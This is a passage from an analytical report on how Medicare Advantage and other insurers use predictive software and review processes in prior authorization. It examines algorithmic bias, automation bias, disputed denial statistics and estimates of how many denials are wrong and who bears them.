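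UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide that helps staff and families plan care, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria. A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 included a note that a coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the note was an error if it implied that the program decided admissions. Even if the program makes no decisions, its estimate can determine when payment stops if case managers have to match it to meet their goals. The class action over Carol Clemens's nursing care, which Ziegler describes, raises the same dispute.

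Staff goals can favour denial even when they aren't tied to a prediction. Gail Miller, a doctor who worked at EviCore, told ProPublica that her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour, or one every four minutes. In a 2022 email, a CVS manager linked success in cutting "unnecessary" referrals to doctors with how often those doctors denied the requests. If a referral counts as necessary only when the doctor denies the request, reviews that end in approval look like wasted work.

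A savings target also led directly to new software at CVS. In April 2021 a vice president had about a week to find $19.5 million of savings for the Medicare business in 2022. The biggest item on the resulting list was Post-Acute Analytics, a program that monitors patients in nursing facilities. By November CVS expected it to save $77.3 million over three years. If the program worked well, CVS planned to set up a review team and judge the team partly on how much nursing and rehabilitation stays fell. CVS stopped using the program in 2023.

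Humana's case involved training, and the subcommittee found no evidence that software was responsible. In November and December 2021, more than 100 Humana reviewers attended each of two sessions on long-term care hospitals, which treat critically ill patients for weeks at an average cost of more than $47,000 a stay. The expected answer in both sample cases was to deny coverage, and one presentation stressed that these hospitals were a "high cost intervention". Humana's denial rate for them rose from 49.5% in 2021 to 61.4% in 2022. The timing suggests that the sessions mattered, but much of the rise was a return to the 2019 rate of 57.3%, before Humana relaxed its requirements during the pandemic.

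### Predicting cost in place of need

Software can favour low spending even if nobody adjusts a threshold or gives staff a cost target, because its developers may have trained it to predict the wrong thing. Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues showed this in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), a study of a program that health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as more attention from nurses. The program ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care and did not use race as an input.

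The researchers compared about 6,000 Black patients with about 43,500 white patients at a large academic hospital. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients averaged 3.8. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed a problem. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had poorer access to care. The program therefore scored them as healthier than they were. If it had selected equally sick patients at equal rates, the Black share of the selected group would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

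The researchers then worked with the developer, which press reports identified as UnitedHealth's Optum, on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. A 2024 federal rule required hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health money to make reasonable efforts, starting in May 2025, to find and reduce discrimination in such tools. Mello and colleagues cite a survey from before that deadline and report that many insurers do not test their models for bias.

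Insurers' tools, like the program in the 2019 study, predict one thing as a substitute for another, although that program allocated extra help and did not decide coverage. nH Predict relies on how long earlier patients stayed, which may not be how long they needed to stay. The CVS model predicted whether CVS's staff would approve a request, which may differ from whether the request met Medicare's rules.

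In December 2022 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to find post-acute cases in which patients were likely to appeal. A director described the aim as "making the correct decision early in the process", which would spare those patients an appeal. However, a patient's likelihood of appealing is a poor guide to whether the denial is wrong. In the earlier example, a plan gained $910 on average by wrongly refusing a $1,000 service when 10% of patients appealed. The gain would be only $550 for patients with a 50% chance of appealing, but $991 for those with a 1% chance. A plan that used the model to decide which refusals to reconsider would correct its mistakes mainly for patients likely to appeal.

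The subcommittee did not report that UnitedHealthcare ever used such a model. CVS made predicting the volume of appeals a "top priority" in March 2020 but never put its model into use.

### Learning from past refusals

CVS trained its approval model on requests from 2017 and most of 2018, then tested it on later ones. The model counted as accurate whenever it matched the staff's decisions, even if those decisions were wrong.

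In the earlier example, an insurer wrongly refuses 100 requests and reverses eight of them on appeal. Even if the developers change the records of those eight cases to approvals, the other 92 refusals remain labeled as correct in the data. A new model trained on this data gives similar requests low scores and sends them to reviewers, who refuse some of them again. Those refusals then become training data for the next version.

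The same loop can shorten nursing stays. If case managers end stays after the number of days nH Predict gives, later records will show that similar patients left after that many days, and a model updated with those records will have no data on how they would have done with another week.

Mello and colleagues warn that tools trained on past decisions can entrench errors in this way, and that old records may not reflect changes in coverage policy. In January 2024, CMS restricted Medicare Advantage plans' use of their own criteria to cases where Medicare's rules are not fully established. A model trained on earlier refusals would reproduce decisions based on criteria that plans could no longer apply. These are good reasons for concern, but they come from reasoning about how such tools work. The CVS documents confirm that an insurer trained a model on its past decisions, but they don't show how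 many old errors the model repeated.

A model trained on past decisions can also be more consistent than human reviewers. When Humana asked seven reviewers to judge the same request in June 2020, four voted to refuse it and three to approve it. A model would give identical requests identical scores. Whether this consistency helps patients depends on whether the majority was right.

### What the Senate subcommittee found

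The subcommittee obtained figures, which insurers did not have to publish, on how often each company refused requests for three kinds of post-acute care. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide more intensive therapy than nursing facilities. The last column for Humana and CVS combines the published rates and request counts.

| Insurer and year | Nursing facility | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term care hospital | All three |
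|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare, 2019 | 1.4% | 43.6% | 53.7% | 8.7% |
| UnitedHealthcare, 2022 | 12.6% | 71.4% | 83.7% | 22.7% |
| Humana, 2019 | 7.1% | 55.4% | 57.3% | about 21% |
| Humana, 2022 | 6.3% | 51.3% | 61.4% | about 25% |
| CVS, 2019 | 18.8% | 39.3% | 61.7% | about 24% |
| CVS, 2022 | 19.7% | 48.1% | 72.5% | about 26% |

UnitedHealthcare refused about 74,500 of these requests in 2022, up from about 22,000 in 2019. Its denial rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%, so anyone looking at the public figures would have missed the change. The rise in refusals coincided with the move to naviHealth and several automation projects, so it is reasonable to suspect that they contributed. But UnitedHealthcare started far below its two rivals and ended slightly below them, so it may have been adopting what was already normal in the industry, with or without help from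 software.

At CVS the denial rate barely changed, but requests subject to prior authorization grew by 57.5%, while membership grew by about 40%. Denials therefore rose by about 70%. In 2022 the company shelved a plan to reduce prior authorization because the lost savings would be "too large to move forward".

Insurers have a strong incentive to refuse nursing-facility stays. In 2022 an average stay cost traditional Medicare about $14,650, while 30 days of home health visits cost about $1,907. UnitedHealthcare handled more than four times as many home health requests in naviHealth's first full year as in the year before. The company attributed the growth to its business strategy, including new authorization requirements, and said patients had come to prefer care at home. The subcommittee could not tell how many of these patients had first been refused a nursing facility.

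Less post-acute care does not necessarily mean worse health. Healthcare Dive describes a study of retired Ohio state employees who gained the option of leaving a Medicare Advantage plan for traditional Medicare. Retirees in traditional Medicare went to intensive rehabilitation facilities more often, but the two groups did not differ in deaths or hospital readmissions within 30 days. Thirty days is too short to show whether people recovered the ability to walk or live alone.

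High denial rates continued after the period the subcommittee studied. Healthcare Brew's *Medicare Advantage organizations are denying some post-acute care at high rates* reports that in June 2024, 19 companies refused almost two-thirds of requests for long-term care hospitals and more than half of those for inpatient rehabilitation.

### The claim that AI denies 16 times as often

According to the Senate report, Humana's denial rate for post-acute care in 2022 was more than 16 times its denial rate for all prior authorization requests. This figure is the source of a widely repeated claim that AI denies care 16 times as often as people do, but the report does not compare denials by AI with denials by people.

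Humana's ratio of post-acute to overall refusal rates is large because the company refused so few requests overall. Given its post-acute rate of about 25%, the ratio implies an overall rate of about 1.5%. UnitedHealthcare refused post-acute requests almost as often, but its ratio was only three because its overall rate was 7.6%. Humana is a poor example of the dangers of AI because the subcommittee said it could not tell from its evidence how far Humana used automation to deny requests.

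Organisations described the figure differently as they repeated it. In *How AI is leading to more prior authorization denials*, an American Medical Association article, Lubell (2025) wrote that AI tools "have been accused of" denial rates up to 16 times higher than is typical. The North Carolina Medical Society wrote that the Senate report had found AI denying claims up to 16 times more often than human reviewers.

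The academic paper *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence* (Raza, Gerke and colleagues, 2026) also overstates the report, saying it concluded that denial rates at all three insurers jumped after they increased their use of AI. That fits UnitedHealthcare's timeline, but the subcommittee called CVS's rate relatively stable and linked Humana's rise to training sessions.

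### AI-aided review compared with human review

The Conversation's *Medicare is Experimenting With Having AI Review Claims* (2026), republished by the University of Southern California's Schaeffer Center, makes a more careful claim. It says the available evidence suggests that AI-aided prior authorization leads to more denials and larger reductions in care than review without AI. The two health economists who wrote it have studied the subject, so their judgement deserves some weight. But the article does not describe the studies behind this claim, so readers cannot tell how large the effect is or how well the researchers separated it from other changes. The article also says that research on these models is limited and that little is known about their accuracy.

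They suggest a plausible mechanism in which companies use the time AI saves to have people review more of the cases it flags. UnitedHealthcare tested a tool that pointed reviewers to the relevant evidence in a file and found that it saved six to ten minutes per request. At $50 an hour, that saves $5 to $8 per request, which makes it profitable to review cheaper services.

UnitedHealthcare also tested a model in early 2021 that either approved requests automatically or set them aside for staff. The model took into account how often the company already refused a service and how much money automation would save. According to the minutes of a company meeting, the test sped up handling, and it increased denials because reviewers found evidence against the treatment that the original review had missed.

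If that explanation is right, the model helped reviewers make more accurate decisions. The subcommittee's quotations from the minutes do not show how much denials rose or whether independent doctors checked them. The number of denials also depends on what the reviewers were looking for, because software that finds missed reasons to refuse will increase denials even if the original reviewers missed just as many reasons to approve.

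HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) provides the best recent comparison across companies. In June 2024, naviHealth denied 14% of nursing-facility requests, plans that made their own decisions denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. These figures are consistent with naviHealth's methods leading to more denials, but they are weak evidence about AI, because the plans that hired naviHealth may have different members or stricter policies, and the other reviewers may use software too. Denial rates at individual companies ranged from 0.4% to 23%, so differences between insurers could easily produce a three-point gap.

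A plan could answer the question for its own tool by randomly assigning requests to reviewers with and without the tool, then asking independent doctors to check both sets of decisions. Counting denials alone would not be enough, because a better tool might correctly lead to more denials.

### Whether reviewers follow the machine

All three insurers in the Senate investigation said that their automation could only approve requests and that people made every medical denial. CVS acknowledged that reviewers could see its tools' recommendations but said it did not direct reviewers to read them or base decisions on them. Humana preferred the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that clinicians made the final decision. Human review protects patients only if reviewers are willing and able to disagree with the software.

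Experiments in hospital medicine suggest that clinicians often follow bad advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour, David Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. They diagnosed 73% correctly without help. A reasonably accurate model improved their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, but a deliberately biased model reduced it by 11.3 points. Showing the clinicians which parts of an X-ray had influenced the biased model did not significantly help.

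Experience offers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. Radiologists can also make the opposite mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gave too little weight to AI predictions that were often better than their own.

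Insurance reviewers might be better or worse than these clinicians at catching the software's errors. They apply written criteria, which can make an error easier to spot than it is on a scan. But they may have less time, such as the four minutes per case at EviCore or the 1.2 seconds at Cigna, and goals that favour agreeing with the software. Amy Killelea, a Georgetown University researcher, told KFF Health News that it is unclear what counts as "meaningful human review". In an AMA survey of 1,000 doctors, only 24% said that qualified clinicians consistently review medical denials. But doctors outside an insurer see little of its review process, so the survey mainly measures their trust in it.

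Insurers could run a similar experiment on their own staff. Humana already had 128 reviewers judge the same sample case at its November 2021 session. The company could give half of such a group an incorrect machine recommendation to refuse a valid request, then compare the two halves' approval rates.

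## How many denials are wrong

Insurers publish how often they deny requests and how often they reverse a denial on appeal, but neither figure is the share of denials that were wrong. To find that share, someone has to check the files from a random sample of denials, including the ones nobody appealed, against the coverage rules. The US health department's inspector general did this for Medicare Advantage, using denials from a single week in June 2019.

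### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appeal roughly one denial in ten, and plans reverse about eight in ten of those. It is tempting to conclude that 80% of denials are wrong, but the 80% covers only the denials that somebody appealed. Let a be the appeal rate and r the overturn rate, as before, and let u be the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every denial the plan upheld was right, the share of all denials that were wrong is

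a × r + (1 − a) × u

If patients appeal 100 of 1,000 denials and win 80, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. It is 8% if the 900 unappealed denials were all correct, and 98% if they were all wrong. The gap between these limits equals the share of denials that patients don't appeal, so it narrows only when they appeal a larger share. A higher overturn rate raises both limits by the same amount.

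The true figure is probably much nearer the bottom of that range, because people don't appeal at random. A doctor who knows the plan's rules will contest a denial that plainly breaks them and may let a doubtful one go, so u should be well below 80%. But the decision to appeal also depends on things unrelated to the merits, such as the price of the treatment and whether the office has staff to write the letter. The inspector general's reviewers found that one plan had wrongly denied a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome on the grounds that the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Even when a denial is clearly wrong, a doctor may not think $112 is worth the paperwork.

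KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that the share of denials appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, and that more than 80% of appeals succeeded every year. The additional appeals were apparently about as strong as the earlier ones, which suggests that plans would have reversed many more denials if more had been appealed. Kaiser's plans had both the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and the lowest overturn rate (51%), the opposite of what we would expect if people appealed only their best cases. Kaiser is unusual, though, since it runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors.

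A reversal also doesn't prove the first decision was a mistake, because the appeal may have supplied documents that the first request lacked. If half of the 80 reversals were of this kind, the lower limit would fall from 8% to 4%. A plan may also reverse a denial because paying for the treatment costs less than disputing it. A failed appeal doesn't prove the denial was right either, since the company that issued the denial usually decides the appeal.

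### What insurers report

Medicare Advantage plans made 52.8 million prior authorization decisions in 2024 and denied 4.1 million requests. About a quarter of those denials were partial, such as approving 10 of 14 therapy sessions. Patients and doctors did not appeal about 3.6 million of the denials. The table applies the formula to these figures and to three other sets of published data.

| Decisions | Denial rate | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Lowest and highest possible share of denials that were wrong |
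|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% to 98% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing-facility admissions, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorization, 2022 | 27.6% | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% to 95% |
| Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, claims, 2024 | 19% | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% to 99.8% |

Traditional Medicare had the highest denial rate, although its contractors gain nothing by denying requests. CMS requires prior authorization there for only a few services, mostly ones it suspected were overused. A payer that reviews only suspect services will deny a large share of what it reviews, so a high denial rate is not evidence of wrongful denials.

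The nursing-facility figures come from HHS OIG, which studied 19 Medicare Advantage companies. Plans reversed 97% of the appealed denials that naviHealth, UnitedHealth's post-acute care company, had issued. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. When a company reverses almost every appealed denial, either its reviewers are refusing valid requests or the first file routinely lacks something that the appeal supplies. In the second case, the company could ask for the missing information before refusing.

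Appeals over more intensive care succeeded less often. HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* reports that the same companies reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. For rehabilitation, the rate ranged from 14% at one company to 86% at another. Differences between their patients can hardly explain a gap that wide, so the overturn rate probably depends as much on how a company handles appeals as on how well it made the first decision.

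The marketplace figures cover policies that people buy for themselves on the federal website HealthCare.gov and, unlike the other rows, concern claims for care already given. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers denied 85 million of 451 million in-network claims, with rates from 3% to 36% depending on the insurer. Only 5% of the reasons insurers gave were about medical necessity. Another 25% were administrative, such as a duplicate bill or missing information, and 36% fell under "other". The count leaves out claims that an insurer first denied and then paid when the provider resubmitted them, so it misses some mistakes that providers fixed quickly.

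Since 2026, a federal rule has required insurers in most public programmes and on HealthCare.gov to post prior authorization statistics on their websites. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) collected the first of these statistics, covering 2025, from 14 large insurers.

| Market | Average denial rate, non-urgent requests | Lowest and highest insurer | Overturn rate |
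|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 5% (Elevance), 17% (UnitedHealth) | 67% |
| Medicaid plans | 14% | 2% (L.A. Care), 23% (Independence) | 47% |
| Marketplace plans | 18% | 3% (GuideWell), 25% (Centene) | 43% |

Insurers did not have to publish their appeal rates, so we cannot calculate even upper and lower limits on how many denials were wrong from these data. KFF cites HHS OIG's suggestion that Medicare Advantage plans may reverse more denials because an independent reviewer automatically checks any denial they uphold.

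Denial rates, which range from 2% to 25%, only partly reflect strictness because insurers decide different numbers of requests per member. In 2024 UnitedHealth decided one Medicare Advantage request per member and denied 12.8%, or 12.8 denials per 100 members. Elevance denied 4.2% but decided three requests per member, so it issued 12.6 denials per 100 members. Humana, with 2.2 requests per member and a 5.8% denial rate, also issued 12.8. Centene had many requests and a high denial rate, and issued about 36.

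The apparent jump in Medicare Advantage denials from 7.7% in 2024 to 12% in 2025 may come partly or entirely from the method. Insurers did not have to publish the number of requests, so KFF weighted their 2025 rates by membership. This gives more weight to companies like UnitedHealth that review fewer requests per member and deny a larger share of them. If UnitedHealth and Elevance had been the same size in 2024, their average denial rate would have been 8.5% weighted by members and 6.4% weighted by requests. The 2025 figures also cover only six companies.

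Even one company's rate can vary with how it is calculated. KFF's *Insurers' Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight Into What Gets Approved* notes that UnitedHealthcare's website listed a 95% approval rate for Medicare Advantage. That is hard to reconcile with the 17% denial rate KFF later calculated from reports on individual contracts.

### The "90% error rate" of nH Predict

A widely repeated claim is that nH Predict, naviHealth's program for estimating how long patients will need nursing care, is wrong 90% of the time. The number comes from the opening paragraph of the *Class Action Complaint* (2023), in which the estates of two patients, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, accuse UnitedHealth and naviHealth of using a model that they know "has a 90% error rate".

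Thirty-seven paragraphs later, the plaintiffs explain the figure by alleging that more than 90% of denials are reversed on internal appeal or by an administrative law judge. They allege this "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but does not claim to know first-hand. The 90% is therefore an alleged overturn rate, not an error rate for nH Predict, which would compare the days it predicted with the days patients turned out to need.

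The plaintiffs also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. That figure comes from a KFF analysis of marketplace plans in 2021, which cover mostly younger people, so it is weak evidence about Medicare Advantage. If 0.2% of denials were appealed and 90% of those were reversed, appeals would have shown 0.18% of all denials to be wrong and left 99.8% untested.

An overturn rate also counts a wrong denial as correct if the appeal fails, which may have happened in Lokken's case. He was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for his nursing-facility care from July 1 to July 20, 2022, then stopped, saying more days were not medically necessary. He and his family appealed and lost, but his estate says he was entitled to more care.

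The 90% figure is plausible as an overturn rate, since plans reversed 97% of naviHealth's appealed denials in June 2024. But those denials were for admission to a nursing facility, while the dispute over nH Predict is mainly about when payment stops. UnitedHealth says it does not use the program to make coverage decisions. The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) repeats both figures. According to the *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), the two sides were still arguing in August 2026 over which defenses UnitedHealth could raise, so no trial had tested the 90% figure.

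### The inspector general's random sample

For its 2022 report, HHS OIG asked 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage companies, which covered almost 80% of members, to list every denial they issued June 1–7, 2019. It randomly selected 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials from the resulting list of about 283,000, then removed 70 that did not belong, such as duplicate bills. Coding experts checked the remaining 430 against the coverage and billing rules, and doctors also reviewed the 162 files that involved a question of medical need.

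| | Prior authorization | Payment for care already given |
|---|---|---|
| Denials reviewed | 247 | 183 |
| Wrongful denials | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| 95% confidence interval | 8.9% to 19.3% | 11.7% to 26.8% |
| Wrongful denials that the plan reversed within three months | 2.8% | 6.3% |

The intervals are wide because each file stands for many denials. One company issued more than half of all the payment denials, and HHS OIG could use only 31 of the 70 files it drew from that company. Each of those files represented more than 2,000 denials.

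About four-fifths of the wrongful prior authorization denials were still in force three months later. In one case, the plan denied a stay in a rehabilitation facility to a 67-year-old who had just had a stroke, had trouble swallowing and was at high risk of pneumonia. HHS OIG's doctors judged that the patient needed the stay. The plan had not reversed the denial when HHS OIG collected the file, so it would not have shown up in an overturn rate.

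AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected that the report gave a misleading impression. ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) quotes AHIP's argument that plans approved 95% of requests in 2018 and that the reviewers faulted only 33 of 247 denials. Plans do approve most requests. If they deny 5% of requests and 13.3% of those denials are wrong, they wrongly deny about one request in 150. But for a patient who has been denied, the relevant figure is the share of denials that are wrong, which was more than one in eight. At that week's pace, the 15 companies would have wrongly denied about 85,000 prior authorization requests and 1.5 million payment requests in a year.

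The audit can also be used to estimate u. Plans in the sample reversed every wrongful prior authorization denial that somebody appealed, so nobody had appealed almost any of the wrongful denials still in force. These made up 10.5% of all denials (13.3% − 2.8%). Patients and doctors did not appeal about 92.5% of denials in 2019, so u is roughly 11%. Plans reversed more than 80% of the denials that were appealed, so people do seem to choose strong cases.

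The share of reversals that correct a mistake is less certain. In 2018, plans reversed 86,193 prior authorization denials on appeal, or 5.7% of the 1.5 million they had issued. In the 2019 sample, only 2.8% of denials were both wrongful and reversed. If the two years were alike, about half of all reversals followed a denial that HHS OIG's reviewers would have called correct. But the confidence interval for the 2.8% reaches 5.7%, and some appeals take longer than three months, so nearly every reversal may have corrected a mistake.

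If 11% of unappealed denials were also wrong in 2024, then 15% to 19% of all Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials that year were wrong, depending on whether half or all of the reversals corrected mistakes. That is 600,000 to 800,000 denials. The true number could easily lie outside this range, because the estimate relies on a small sample from one week five years earlier.

Since that week, CMS has restricted plans' use of their own criteria, which should have reduced wrongful denials if plans complied and made more denials wrongful if they did not. HHS OIG's 2026 reports on post-acute care don't show which happened, because they count appeal outcomes and OIG did not have doctors re-examine a random sample of denials.

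### Wrongful approvals

CMS measures Medicare's wrongful approvals every year by drawing a random sample of traditional Medicare claims, asking the providers for the medical records and checking whether each payment followed the rules. It estimated that 7.66% of the money traditional Medicare paid in fiscal year 2024, or $31.7 billion, was improper. Most improper payments involve missing or inadequate records, so some of the care may have been appropriate, as with the facet-joint procedures.

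The inspector general also audits individual providers. HHS OIG's *Nearly All Skilled Nursing Services Provided by Pinnacle Multicare Nursing and Rehabilitation* recommended that the facility refund $31.2 million because its staff had billed under the wrong payment codes and had not done enough to verify that patients needed skilled nursing. Medicare Advantage plans are accused of denying this type of care too readily, but the audit supports the insurers' argument that someone should check the requests.

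The 7.66% and 13.3% figures are not comparable. The first is a share of dollars paid by traditional Medicare, which reviews few claims before paying them, and the second is a share of denials by private plans, which review many. A fair comparison would need both error rates for the same payer.

The government estimates overpayments every year but not wrongful denials, for several reasons. Federal law requires agencies to estimate their improper payments annually, and nearly all of what they find is overpayment. Auditors can recover overpayments, so an audit can pay for itself. When a Medicare Advantage plan wrongly denies a treatment, the government has nothing to recover. The annual estimate for Medicare Advantage therefore checks whether patients' diagnoses justified what the government paid the plan, not whether the plan paid for the care it owed.

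Wrongful denials are also harder to judge, since the patient may never have received the care and the file may contain little information. But HHS OIG was able to judge 430 files, and each year CMS audits some Medicare Advantage companies and reads a sample of their denials. In 2015 it cited more than half of the contracts it audited for inappropriate denials. CMS uses these reviews to find violations but does not calculate an error rate from them.

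### How many of the errors involve AI

The share of wrongful denials due to AI is unknown because public data rarely show whether a decision involved AI. The new federal rule doesn't require insurers to report why they denied a request, what service it was for, or what software they used. HHS OIG's 2026 summaries don't show which decisions involved software either.

The causes HHS OIG found for wrongful denials in its 2019 sample mostly predate AI. Most wrongful payment denials came from staff mistakes or badly programmed claims systems. One reviewer denied a $50 nursing-facility claim because they did not know that the plan's network rules covered it. Another missed an approval in the file and denied $336 for a cancer patient's radiation treatment. An insurer with a good language model might have caught both errors. Wrongful prior authorization denials often came from criteria that Medicare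 does not have, and software that applied those criteria perfectly would have made the same denials.

A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approve or deny using technology such as AI. The numbers would depend heavily on what counts as using such technology. Insurers say a clinician makes every medical denial, so a plan could report that AI had denied nothing, even if software had chosen which requests the clinician saw and drafted the summary the clinician read. To be useful, the data would have to record each tool that handled a request.

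## Who bears the wrongful denials

Suppose a plan wrongly denies 100 requests from salaried office workers and 100 from hourly workers. Forty of the office workers contest the denial and 36 win, while ten of the hourly workers contest it and nine win. The plan made the same number of mistakes in each group and reversed nine in ten contested denials in both, but 64 office workers and 91 hourly workers are left with a wrongful denial.

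A wrongful denial lasts only if nobody gets the payer to reverse it, so these errors tend to settle on the people for whom contesting costs most. Contesting is worth the trouble when

p × V > c

where p is the chance of winning, V is what the patient gains from a reversal, and c is the cost of contesting in time, money and worry. Worry can be a large part of c. In focus groups for the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, a man in his thirties said he had paid for denied lab tests himself because he was afraid of what an unpaid bill might do to his credit. Other participants said their doctors' offices had threatened to send their bills to debt collectors while the insurer was still considering the appeal.

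To find out which groups suffer more wrongful denials, experts would have to read the files of patients from each group. The inspector general's sample contained only 33 wrongful prior authorization denials, too few to compare richer and poorer patients. Researchers can compare many more patients using billing records, but they count correct and wrongful denials together.

### Whose claims insurers deny

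US law requires most private plans to cover certain preventive care at no cost to the patient. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* (Hoagland, Yu and Horný, 2024) studied seven such services, including cholesterol tests, breast cancer screening and contraception. It used 2017–2020 billing records for 1.5 million people with employer or marketplace insurance. A data company had linked the records to details of income, education and race from sources such as purchases and voter registration.

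Insurers denied claims from 1.34% of the visits, and the table shows how that rate varied. The third column converts the raw rates into odds. The last column gives the researchers' estimate after they compared patients with the same insurer, in the same region and using the same kind of service.

| Patients | Denial rate | Raw odds of denial | Adjusted odds of denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household income under $30,000 | 2.11% | 2.1 times those of the $100,000 group | 1.43 times |
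| Household income of $100,000 or more | 1.02% | | |
| Asian | 2.72% | 2.4 times those of white patients | 1.54 times |
| Hispanic | 2.44% | 2.2 times | 1.16 times |
| Black | 2.04% | 1.8 times | 1.19 times |
| White | 1.13% | | |
| High school education or less | 1.79% | 1.6 times those of college graduates | 0.99 times |
| College degree | 1.14% | | |

The adjustment removes the whole gap by education and most of the gap between Hispanic and white patients. Those gaps therefore come largely from where people live, which insurer they have and what care they receive, although a patient whose insurer denies more claims still gets the bill. The gaps that remain could come from the plan an employer chose, a doctor's billing office, or language barriers. The researchers also mention possible discrimination by automated claims processing, but had no data on the insurers' software.

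Some of these denials were correct. Many insurers, for example, cover only one wellness visit a year. The researchers also had to identify preventive care from billing codes, and income and race were missing for almost 30% of visits. If the patients with missing data were mostly people without a credit record or voter registration, the true gaps may be larger.

Denials also varied by service. Insurers denied 3.06% of diabetes screenings and 2.84% of depression screenings. About half of the diabetes denials were for billing errors, which a doctor's office can often fix by correcting a code. For depression screening and contraception, insurers said the plan did not cover the benefit in about 59% of denials. A patient who disputes one of these coverage denials has to argue about what the law requires.

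Sick people face more denials even if payers treat every request alike, because they need more approvals. Earlier figures suggested that Medicare Advantage plans wrongly deny about one request in 150. At that rate, if each decision is independent, the chance of at least one wrongful denial in a year is 1.3% for a person who needs two approvals and about 12.5% for a person who needs 20. *Prior Authorization Is Source of Greatest Patient Burdens in the Health System* (Caffrey, 2026) reports a KFF poll in which 57% of people with a chronic condition said an insurer had denied, delayed or altered a service within two years. Disabled people who need repeated therapy or equipment presumably also face a higher risk, but Hoagland and colleagues did not compare them with other patients.

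The poorest people on Medicaid may face the strictest plans. According to Hoagland and colleagues, the inspector general's 2023 review of Medicaid managed care found that prior authorization denials were concentrated in plans whose members had especially low incomes.

### Who gets a denial reversed

The same researchers then followed 51,299 denied claims from privately insured adults between 2017 and 2019 (UMass Amherst, *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials*). The Health Policy Institute of Ohio (2025) quotes their main finding, that claims from households with incomes below $50,000 were the least likely to be contested or reversed.

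Reversal rates differ little by income. OR Manager's *Low-income patients face uphill battle overturning insurance claim denials, study shows* (2025) reports a rate of about 48% for low-income households and 52% for those above $100,000. If these rates applied to the preventive visits, 1.10% of visits by the poorest patients would end in a lasting denial, compared with 0.49% for the richest. The poorest patients' rate would be 2.2 times that of the richest, up from 2.1 times at the first decision. The calculation mixes two samples with slightly different income groups, but it suggests that most of the gap comes from the first decision.

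Black, Hispanic and other minority patients were generally less likely to contest a denial, but more likely to succeed when they or their doctors did. The inequality p × V > c predicts this pattern if contesting is harder for these patients (a higher c), because they will then contest only when they are confident of winning. The researchers also suggest this explanation, along with bias and understaffed doctors' offices. If it is right, these patients had a fair chance of reversing many of the denials they let stand.

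Low-income patients contested denials less often and also won less often when they did. The burden of contesting cannot by itself explain both results. Something else must lower their chance of winning, such as a plan with more exclusions or a billing office that writes weaker appeals.

The money at stake is often small. HealthExec's *Patients making under $50K are less likely to have claim denials reversed* reports that a successful challenge saved an average of $136, or 40% of what the patient owed. Someone who earns $15 an hour and misses an eight-hour shift to make the calls loses $120. With an even chance of winning, the expected gain is $68, so it makes sense to give up.

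The UMass researchers found no link between education and contesting a denial. But *Disparate Patient Advocacy When Facing Unaffordable and Problematic Medical Bills* (Duffy, Frasco and Trish, 2024), a representative survey of Americans, found that less educated people and those with less financial knowledge were less likely to contact the billing office about bills they disagreed with or could not afford. Most people who did contact it got a correction, some financial relief or at least a better understanding of the bill.

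The difference may arise because the survey asked what patients did, while billing records also include challenges by doctors' offices. The UMass researchers could not tell who had started each challenge. Michal Horný, who led the study, points out that a doctor's office finds it easier to collect from one big company than from many patients. A patient without the time or knowledge to challenge a denial may still win if the doctor has a good billing office.

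### Doctors and hospitals with less to spend on appeals

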